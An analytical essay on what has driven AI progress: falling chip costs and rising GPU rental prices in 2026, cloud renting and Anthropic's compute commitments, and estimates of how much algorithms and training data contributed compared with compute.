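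If spending had grown just as fast anyway, the delay would have been moderate. With training costs growing 3.5-fold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, developers would have made up a factor of 37 in just under three years. The hardware view therefore holds only if cheaper chips encouraged developers to spend more. The evidence for that is mixed. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sevenfold between the start of 2023 and mid-2024, from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion, while performance per dollar barely changed. Over the next six quarters, performance per dollar more than doubled, but spending grew only 2.2-fold.

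The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, explains the first surge better than chip prices do. Cheap hardware probably mattered most before then, when developers had small budgets and little revenue to justify larger ones.

### Why renting became dearer in 2026

GPU rental prices fell for almost three years before rising again. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives the range of prices for one-year H100 contracts. The midpoint of that range fell from $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026 and reached $2.40 in April.

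SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers each month and reports the middle half of the prices. It also sells pricing data and arranges some rentals. According to its *The Great GPU Shortage*, half of the providers it asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none available.

Prices rose further by October, but press accounts differ on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 160% for the H200, 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives 143%, 111% and 54% for the same chips, and 9% for the old A100. Both cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used data from the company Ornn.

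The Russian article has probably mixed up two comparisons. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if each chip had lost value steadily over six years. Those two numbers are the lowest and highest increases in the Russian list, so Asianet Newsable's figures for the rise since January are more likely to be right.

The underlying source is the Ornn Compute Price Index. According to Chowdhry (2026), in *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*, it tracks completed transactions at spot prices (prices for immediate use), so it covers a different part of the market from SemiAnalysis' one-year contracts. Neither Ornn nor a16z is a neutral observer. Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?* reports that Ornn also connects renters with providers, and that a16z's crypto fund led one of Ornn's funding rounds.

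Silicon Data, which does not broker rentals, publishes another index. Its figures appear in *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*, an August article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

| Index | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.70 to $2.35 (October 2025 to March 2026) | – |
| Ornn, spot transactions | Up 35% (January to October 2026) | Up 120% (January to October 2026) |
| Silicon Data, about 100 sources | Just under $2 to nearly $3 (January to August 2026) | Just under $5 to $5.50–$5.80 (January to August 2026) |

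All three indexes show the H100's price rising by roughly a third to a half. Their figures for the B200 differ much more, partly because they started from different levels. Silicon Data's price was almost $5 in January, while Tomasz Tunguz, an investor, quotes Ornn's price as $2.31 in early March.

It also matters whether a price is advertised or actually paid. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

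Spot prices also move sharply in both directions. finanzen.at's *Sinkende GPU-Spotpreise werfen Fragen zur Bewertung der NVIDIA-Aktie auf* (2026) reports that Ornn's B200 price peaked at $6.11 on 30 May and fell to $4.22 by 21 June. Prices for the oldest chips may not have risen at all. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) found that the median advertised price of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06 between October 2024 and November 2026, although the listings in the sample changed over that time.

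### How chips can get cheaper while rents rise

The price of a chip and the price of renting it for an hour depend on different things. Price-performance improves when engineers design a better chip and the manufacturer does not raise the price by as much as performance improves. The rent depends on how many working chips are available that month and how much customers will pay to use them. A better chip due next year does not help a developer that needs more compute now.

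The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Rental prices still rose because demand grew faster. SemiAnalysis attributes much of that demand to AI agents, which work through many steps and use far more computing than a chatbot does to give a single answer. By the spring of 2026, customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

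Other shortages delayed new supply. Prices for two common types of computer memory were on course to reach four to five times their level of a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned projects. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, quoted by IBTimes UK, blames a lack of electricity. Epoch AI's series leaves most of this out, because it ends in 2025 and covers the price of the chip or module without the rest of the server. A complete, working machine may have become a worse deal in 2026 even if chips did not.

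Newer machines were still better value than older ones. Hashrate Index's *Announcement* lists new servers at asking prices of $40,555 per H100-generation chip and $68,035 per chip for Blackwell Ultra, the version of Blackwell used in the GB300. The newer chip costs 1.68 times as much and has more than three times the performance, by Epoch AI's measure.

Developers who rent chips could lose the benefit of a new generation within weeks. Ornn's prices, as quoted by Tunguz, imply that an H200 rented for $2.03 an hour in early March and a B200 for $4.95 an hour in late April. A B200 is a little over twice as fast at the same precision, so a developer that switched from an H200 to a B200 between those dates would have paid slightly more for the same amount of work.

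Low rents in 2025 had also hurt the chips' owners. Once a cloud company has installed a chip, renting it out for another hour costs little, so in a glut it will accept a rent too low to repay the purchase price. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* calculated in 2024 that, even with every chip always in use, a new buyer of H100s would lose money over five years at less than $1.65 an hour and would need $2.85 to earn slightly more than 10% a year. By that calculation, the $1.70 of October 2025 barely covered costs. Part of the later rise in rents was therefore a recovery from a price that would have discouraged companies from buying more chips.

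Nvidia could have earned more from the new demand by charging more, but SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia and TSMC, which makes its chips, had barely raised prices. Much of the gain went instead to the owners of scarce chips. Developers with long fixed-price contracts avoided paying more until they had to renew.

### How AI spending pays for better chips

A company must spend a great deal on designing an advanced chip before it sells any. If it expects to sell millions, it can spread that cost across them and afford a larger design team. Nvidia spent about $1.3 billion on research and development in its 2016 financial year and about $12.9 billion in its 2025 financial year, by which time most of its revenue came from data centres.

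The demand also changed Nvidia's designs. In 2017 it began adding circuits specifically for the matrix multiplication that neural networks rely on. Google had started using its own AI chips two years earlier, because it expected to run neural networks on a scale that justified the cost of designing the chips. This is the feedback Kurzweil described, and it makes Hooker's lottery less random, since companies now fund hardware to suit the method that has succeeded.

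Other markets also fund better chips. TSMC developed several generations of its manufacturing technology largely for phones, and AI chips benefited later. But gamers, whose purchases made AlexNet possible, now account for only a small part of Nvidia's sales. A lasting fall in AI spending would slow the growth of compute immediately, because buyers would order fewer chips, and again some years later, because chips would improve more slowly.

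## The view that rented compute widened who could build AI

Cheaper chips help only those who can get enough of them. A large training run needs thousands at once, and few new companies can afford to buy that many. Cloud companies let them rent chips instead. Supporters of this view think the cloud sped up AI progress because more people could test their ideas, and those whose ideas worked could get more chips within weeks. They can point to OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

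### How renting helps a new developer

A developer that buys chips pays for them before it knows whether its idea works, and it cannot get all of its money back if the idea fails. Renting turns this fixed cost into a variable one that the developer can stop paying.

The saving from renting depends on how long the developer needs the chips. Suppose a training run keeps 256 of Nvidia's A100 chips busy for 24 days. At the 2020 list price of $15,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3.8 million to buy. Renting them at $4 an hour each would cost about $590,000 for the run, but $9 million for a full year, more than twice the purchase price. Renting therefore suits developers that need many chips for a short time or do not yet know how many they will need. Those that use chips all year have good reason to buy them or negotiate a cheaper long-term contract.

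Renting also saves time. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and a competitor with rented chips could train several models in that period.

Clouds also leave fewer chips idle, because customers take turns. Suppose ten research teams each need a 256-chip cluster in one month out of five, independently of the others. If every team owns a cluster, the chips are idle 80% of the time. Four shared clusters would have a 97% chance of being enough in any given month (by the binomial distribution), and their chips would be busy about half the time. The benefit shrinks when everyone wants chips in the same month, as happened in the shortage that pushed up rents in 2026.

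A start-up that cannot afford to rent computing can give a cloud company shares in exchange for it. The cloud company usually spends less than a dollar to supply a dollar's worth of computing, especially on chips that would otherwise sit idle, so it can offer a bigger deal than an investor who has only cash. The start-up gets chips early but has to use that supplier's machines. In November 2025, for example, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

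### Start-up funding after Amazon opened its cloud

The best-known study of how clouds affect new companies is *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Michael Ewens, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, 2018). Amazon began renting storage and servers to the public in 2006, and the paper treats this as a natural experiment, an event that changes conditions for some companies but not others without a researcher arranging it.

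They separated the industry segments in which start-ups could save a lot by renting servers, such as web services, from those in which they could save little. They then compared how funding changed in the two groups:

effect of the cloud = change in segments that gained from it − change in other segments

The subtraction removes anything that affected all start-ups equally, such as a general shortage of capital. It gives the right answer only if funding in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.

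First investments shrank by about a fifth in the segments that gained from the cloud, relative to other segments. Investors put small sums into more companies, backed younger and less experienced founders, were less involved in running the companies and abandoned more of them. Ewens and colleagues call this "spray and pray" investing. When a first test of an idea becomes cheap, investors can afford to test many ideas and wait for the results before they commit large sums.

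This is good evidence that rented computing allowed a wider range of people to start technology companies. It is only indirect evidence about AI capability, because Ewens and colleagues measured funding, not what companies built. A web start-up in 2006 could also learn a lot from a few rented servers, but a frontier language model needs thousands of chips. The same study found that funding shifted away from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and are less informative, which might have included ambitious AI research. Scaling laws have since made early AI experiments more informative by letting developers predict the results of large training runs from small ones.

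### EleutherAI, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server who wanted to make an open alternative to GPT-3. They owned no large computers, but Google lent them its AI chips, called TPUs, through a free programme for researchers. In June 2021 they released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train, a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute, and performed about as well as the version of GPT-3 closest to it in size.

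For their next large model, GPT-NeoX-20B, the volunteers used 96 A100 chips from CoreWeave, then a little-known company that had moved from cryptocurrency mining into cloud computing. Training took about 1,830 hours, or 176,000 chip-hours. When they released the model in February 2022, it was one of the largest language models that anyone could download. But it had 20 billion adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, which was almost two years old by then.

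Stable Diffusion, an image generator, reached a much wider public. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed it, and the start-up Stability AI supplied the compute by renting 256 A100 chips from Amazon. Training took 150,000 chip-hours, according to the model's documentation. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, put the cost at $600,000 at market prices, or $4 per chip-hour. OpenAI had announced its own image generator, DALL-E 2, four months before Stable Diffusion's release in August 2022, but controlled who could use it. Stable Diffusion was free to download and ran on a gaming graphics card.

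The $600,000 covers neither the earlier experiments nor the researchers' pay. The cloud made it easy to start, but staying in business cost far more. Forbes reported in 2024 that Stability AI had expected to spend about $99 million on rented computing in 2023, against revenue of about $11 million.

OpenAI's case is different, because Microsoft built machines specifically for it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In May 2020, Microsoft announced a supercomputer in its Azure cloud for OpenAI's sole use, with more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster. Buying the hardware for GPT-4 would have used up most of Microsoft's 2019 investment.

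In January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest far more in OpenAI, reportedly $10 billion. Semafor, a news site, reported later that year that a large part of it took the form of cloud computing. The deal gave OpenAI, a small company, access to one of the world's largest computers years before its products could have paid for one. Nobody else could rent the machine, so this was very different from the open market that EleutherAI and Stability AI relied on. OpenAI got access by giving one supplier, Microsoft, a large claim on its future profits.

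### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the most detailed public account of a frontier AI developer renting compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its revenue rose much faster, from $1.16 billion to $16.3 billion. As a share of revenue, compute spending fell from about 200% to 55%, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

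At most 27% of that compute went to serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware calculated this figure in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* by dividing the $2.38 billion cost of serving those customers by Anthropic's total compute bill. The figure is an upper limit because the $2.38 billion may include costs other than compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.9 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic therefore rents chips mainly to build better models, which supports the claim that clouds affect AI progress directly.

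The share for customers may be higher than 27%, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also run Claude for their own clients. Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips they use for this would have added roughly 25% to Anthropic's compute in 2025. If the same was true in 2026, and if the $8.95 billion doesn't include those chips, the upper limit on the customer share rises to about 41%.

### How fixed costs returned

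Renting at this scale has lost much of its original flexibility. Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. When demand grew faster than the company had planned for, its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

Anthropic had reserved too little compute for the following quarter, but it could still get billions of dollars' worth at short notice by paying more. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than in its long contracts. That was almost as much as its whole compute bill of $5.6 billion in the second quarter. Together with a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations, the short-term compute turned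 an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million.

The long contracts require Anthropic to pay even if it needs fewer chips than it expected. This table lists the largest signed deals in the prospectus, with terms from Zinner and Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leased equipment) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
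| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Only after a serious breach, or for capacity never delivered |

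On 2 November Anthropic raised its minimum commitment to Google to $121.3 billion, according to Rijo. Its minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft then totaled about $276 billion. Spread evenly over the length of the contracts, that is roughly $35 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that if Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Amazon, it has to pay the difference.

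Estimates of Anthropic's total computing commitments vary because they combine different kinds of promises. The New York Times added up the contracts and got as much as $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that such a sum mixes firm debts with spending that may never happen. It also cites an earlier Reuters report on a confidential draft, in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it unavoidable.

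Anthropic has since published its own total of $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations as of 10 November, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026. A week earlier, Anthropic had estimated another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed price, which its total excludes, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

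Anthropic has committed to spending billions of dollars on compute, but its customers have promised it much less. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many of them can cut back with little or no notice. A developer in this position carries much of the risk of building its own data centres, but it saves the time needed to build them and does not have to raise the whole cost in advance.

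### The clouds as investors and shops

Anthropic's suppliers also help to finance it, on terms that Zinner describes. Google bought about $10 billion of its shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and offered up to $20 billion more, subject to conditions that include revenue targets. Amazon bought about $5 billion and offered up to $15 billion more, to be released in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, AMD, Broadcom, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of them, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The public offering itself raised $81.3 billion, so Anthropic no longer depends on its suppliers for most of its capital.

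Anthropic increasingly depends on Amazon, Google and Microsoft for sales. Businesses can buy Claude through their existing accounts with these cloud providers, and such sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and June 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. This is another way clouds make it easier for a young company to enter the market, because the customer has already approved the cloud provider and set up a way to pay.

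Anthropic pays a lot for this service. Its fees to sales partners, which include the three clouds, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. If the clouds received all of that increase, they kept about a third of their $7.8 billion in sales. Part of the fee may cover the chips on which they run Claude, in which case their profit is smaller than that share suggests.

### Whether the clouds have too much control

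Critics argue that cloud computing has given a few companies control over access to AI. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares in the developers, in some cases a part of their revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. The agreements required developers to spend much of the money they received on the investor's own cloud. Cloud companies also got access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff worried that such deals could leave other start-ups with less access to chips and skilled engineers, and could make it costly for the developers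 to change supplier.

The FTC staff had seen confidential contracts, so their description of the terms deserves trust. They did not measure how many start-ups had failed to get compute or whether AI progress had slowed as a result. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the report. In March 2025 the UK's competition authority decided that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but did not control it, and closed its inquiry.

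Defenders of the cloud reply that developers can now choose among suppliers. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with compute in January 2025, and OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, which makes it easier to move some of its work between suppliers. Developers even rent from direct rivals. Anthropic rents from Google, which develops the Gemini models, and from SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

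In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has computing capacity equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), the capacity would arrive in May and June 2026, and Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic later enlarged the deal and expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December, when it should have all the capacity.

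This is strong evidence for the cloud view. The two Colossus sites had held the equivalent of about 550,000 H100s at the end of 2025, so xAI rented out more than half of that capacity while it expanded Colossus 2. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve, and it got the chips within weeks, far faster than it could have built a data centre. But the deal did not add any chips, so it sped up AI progress only if Anthropic made better use of the existing ones than xAI would have, or if the prospect of rent encourages SpaceX to build more.

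Renting from rivals also leaves Anthropic exposed to them. SpaceX, like Anthropic, can cancel on 90 days' notice, so it could take back a large part of Anthropic's capacity in 2027. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the big clouds can see its prices and commercial terms and could favour their own models. It also expects moving its work elsewhere to be expensive and slow, which was one of the FTC staff's concerns.

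Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half, which left plenty for others. But Epoch AI also calculates, as an illustration, that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would use about 80% within five years. University groups and start-ups would then compete with every other user of AI chips for the rest.

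Anthropic wants to rely less on suppliers that compete with it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, under its Anthropic Direct plan other companies will supply the land and power for data centres and run them day to day, and Anthropic will lease the computing capacity inside them. The plan's lease payments already come to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, which very few other developers could afford.

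## The view that better algorithms and data did as much as compute

Better software lets a developer get more from the chips it can afford. People who emphasise software argue that researchers have reduced the compute needed for a given result about as fast as developers have increased the compute they use. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, so software would have to cut the compute needed fivefold a year to account for half of the growth in effective compute.

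Early evidence came from image recognition. In 2020, OpenAI researchers measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's 2012 score. The requirement fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to image-recognition results in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022). They divided the credit using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every possible order of adding the inputs, and found that algorithms had mattered roughly as much as compute. Their summary, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), reports that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months.

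### Tracking the compute needed for a fixed score

Analysts use two methods to estimate the rate of software progress, and OpenAI's is the simpler. They choose a level of capability, list the models that reach it in order of release, and keep only those that used less compute than every earlier one. They then fit a line to the logarithm of compute against release date, and its slope gives the rate.

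*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies this method to language models in ten overlapping bands of capability. The yearly fall in required compute ranges from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. One band gives 300-fold, but moving it up by about two months of frontier progress reduces this to 10-fold. Each estimate is the slope of a line fitted to only a few models, so one unusual model can change it completely. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold improvement every month would compound to an absurd 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, over a year.

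Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied the same method to models from 2023 to 2025. His estimates of annual improvement had a median of 16-fold across capability levels and a weighted average of about 60-fold. The estimate for one level was 30,000-fold. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

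Scher measured how quickly developers can catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. Unlike the first developer to reach it, they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capability with 3% of its training compute. But distillation does little to help a developer build a model better than the best existing one, so fast catch-up does not imply equally fast software progress at the frontier.

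Catch-up rates also depend heavily on which developers are catching up. Mertens and colleagues measured falls in required compute that work out to about 5-fold a year among major developers and 40-fold a year when smaller ones are included.

### Fitting compute, date and capability together

The other method uses all the models at once. An analyst assumes a formula that relates capability to compute and time, then finds the values in the formula that best fit the data. As Ho explains in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), this method avoids choosing one performance level, but it needs a lot of data and assumes a particular scaling law, which is unlikely to be exactly right.

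Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted such a formula to more than 200 language models. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of error in predicting text had halved about every eight months. But they concluded that growth in compute had improved performance more than better algorithms had. Their study covers only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, not the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length.

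The *Rosetta Stone* paper covers more recent models and measures capability with benchmarks instead of prediction error. Its formula is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is the value of additional compute and b is the quality of the software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k).

The researchers estimated k by comparing models of different sizes within the same family, which share algorithms and data, so that software progress would not distort the estimate. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so required compute fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

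These figures are good evidence that better software did as much as compute. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better software accounts for about 0.30 of that. A fivefold increase in compute adds 0.27 (0.168 × ln 5), so the two contributions are almost equal and their sum is close to the observed gain.

However, the result depends heavily on k, and the researchers had only four models in each of the three families. Using only Llama 2 gives a 4-fold yearly fall, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold fall. If additional compute improves capability less, the formula attributes more of the improvement to software.

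Using more models does not solve the problem. When the researchers estimated k from every model with a known training compute, their estimate of software progress fell to 2.7-fold a year. They expected this method to underestimate progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, and the formula attributes some of the software gains to compute. Adding the release date to the regression raised the estimate to 20-fold. But compute and software improve together over time, so a regression cannot separate their effects reliably.

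### The estimates side by side

Ho reviewed the evidence in a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter, which presents its writers' views rather than the institute's. His best guess for all training, including the stages after pretraining, is that the required compute falls 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He warns that this guess might change from day to day.

The last column of the table shows the share of growth in effective compute that each rate would explain if training compute grew fivefold a year. For a tenfold rate, the share is ln 10 / (ln 10 + ln 5) = 59%.

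| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | What it measures | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.8× | Prediction error after pretraining | 39% |
| *Rosetta Stone*, fitted formula | 6× (1–50×) | Benchmark capability at the frontier | 53% |
| *Rosetta Stone*, fixed capability | 10× (2–400×) | Compute needed to match earlier models | 59% |
| Scher | 16–60× | Compute needed to match earlier models | 63–72% |
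| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× (2–50×) | All training | 59% |

Most of the recent central estimates attribute more progress to software than to compute, but their ranges are wide enough that compute could have contributed much more. Ho is somewhat reassured that different methods all suggest a several-fold fall each year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the studies use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and would share any errors in them. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain if software was improving quickly.

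*The Price of Progress* gives a figure of about 3-fold a year, but that figure does not belong in the table because it concerns the cost of running models instead of training them. Lower running costs can widen the use of AI without making the next model cheaper to train. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open models, which many companies can offer, to reduce the effect of changing profit margins. After they removed the fall in hardware prices, a 3-fold yearly gain remained.

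### One example at equal compute

Ho also compares two OpenAI models that used about the same training compute, GPT-3 from May 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from August 2025. The newer model scores much higher on MMLU, the predecessor of the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

gpt-oss-20b spends its compute very differently. Its design, called a mixture of experts, activates only part of the network for each token, or fragment of text. According to OpenAI, it has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion at a time. A common approximation for training compute is

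training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. With the same compute, a model with 3.6 billion active parameters could train on about 15 trillion tokens, almost 50 times as many.

Ho converted the better score into a rate of software progress by estimating how much compute OpenAI's older methods would have needed to reach it. He based the estimate on the relationship between compute and MMLU scores among GPT models that do not reason before answering, and got a rate of 2- to 5-fold a year. Over 5.2 years, that compounds to between 37-fold and about 4,300-fold.

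GPT-4 provides a rough check. It scored about 86% on MMLU, close to gpt-oss-20b's 85%, and used about 68 times GPT-3's training compute. If OpenAI's 2020 methods had needed as much compute as GPT-4 to reach that score, software progress would have been about 2.2-fold a year. Those methods would probably have needed more, because GPT-4 already benefited from three years of improvements, so the 2.2-fold figure is more useful as a lower bound.

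But gpt-oss-20b's training compute understates the compute behind its performance. OpenAI trained it with "large-scale distillation", according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, which required first training a stronger model for it to learn from. It also uses extra inference compute to reason before it answers. So although a developer in 2025 could get far more from GPT-3's compute budget, the example doesn't show that a developer in 2020 could have done so with better algorithms alone.

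### How much of the gain came from data

Ho doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly improvement. At that rate, the methods used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient as those used for GPT-2. He doesn't think the two models' designs look different enough for that.

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what analysts call algorithmic progress came from better training data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from large amounts of AI-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, which closely resemble the tasks in benchmarks.

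Developers also pay experts to write questions and worked answers, and build imitation websites and software for models to practise on. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each have revenue of around $1 billion. On this account, money buys some software progress directly, so part of the growth that analysts attribute to software comes from investment.

Millidge says he has little detailed evidence. His essay's title attributes most algorithmic progress to data, but in the text he claims only "a large fraction". He suggests testing this by training old and new designs on old and new data, with the same compute each time.

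*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, describes a small experiment. The researchers chose one publicly available training recipe and one collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models with combinations of them. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks and calculated how much less compute they needed to match the 2019 result with each newer recipe or collection.

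Better data reduced the compute requirement 12-fold over the six years, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. On a log scale, data therefore supplied about 66% of the gain. The researchers describe the two effects as mostly independent. If so, the 2025 recipe and data together should have given a 44-fold improvement, but the combined improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. Either the two gains overlap more than the researchers suggest, or the measurements are too noisy to separate them well.

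The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 30,000 times less than GPT-3. The researchers think careful filtering may matter less for bigger models, which have room to learn from more of the available text. But they did not test AI-generated data or expert-written material, so they may have missed some of the most valuable improvements in data. They also point out that much research on model design aims to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, a benefit that does not show up in small runs.

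Benchmarks may exaggerate progress if developers choose data to raise benchmark scores. *Rosetta Stone* checked for this by comparing benchmarks that developers publicise with those they do not. Models appeared more capable on the publicised ones, but the difference equalled less than three months of frontier progress and was not statistically significant. Narrow tuning to well-known tests therefore probably explains little of the measured gain, although models may still have improved more on testable work in general than on other work.

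### What counts as software progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that people wrongly treat several similar figures as confirming one another. The halving every eight months reported by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues applies to training, while the 3-fold rate in *The Price of Progress* applies to running models. Byrnes attributes the 3-fold rate mainly to distillation. A reader objected that distillation should give only a one-time benefit, but Byrnes replied that the gains can continue because each better large model can train a better small one.

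Byrnes also examines a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that algorithmic progress was about 4-fold a year. Over seven years, that rate would compound to about 16,000-fold, which Byrnes considers implausible. Amodei was describing the current rate, though, and earlier progress may have been slower.

Some of the difference could come from double counting. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then rewrite the software, which restores utilisation to 60% and improves performance 1.5-fold. An analyst who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation would count that gain twice by also treating it as software progress.

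Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, excluding the Transformer design behind modern language models, have raised training efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He first guessed 3- to 5-fold and raised the figure after readers pointed out innovations he had left out. He has never trained a language model and presents the estimate as tentative. Some methods also produce larger gains with more compute, so part of the measured software progress may come from scaling up old ideas.

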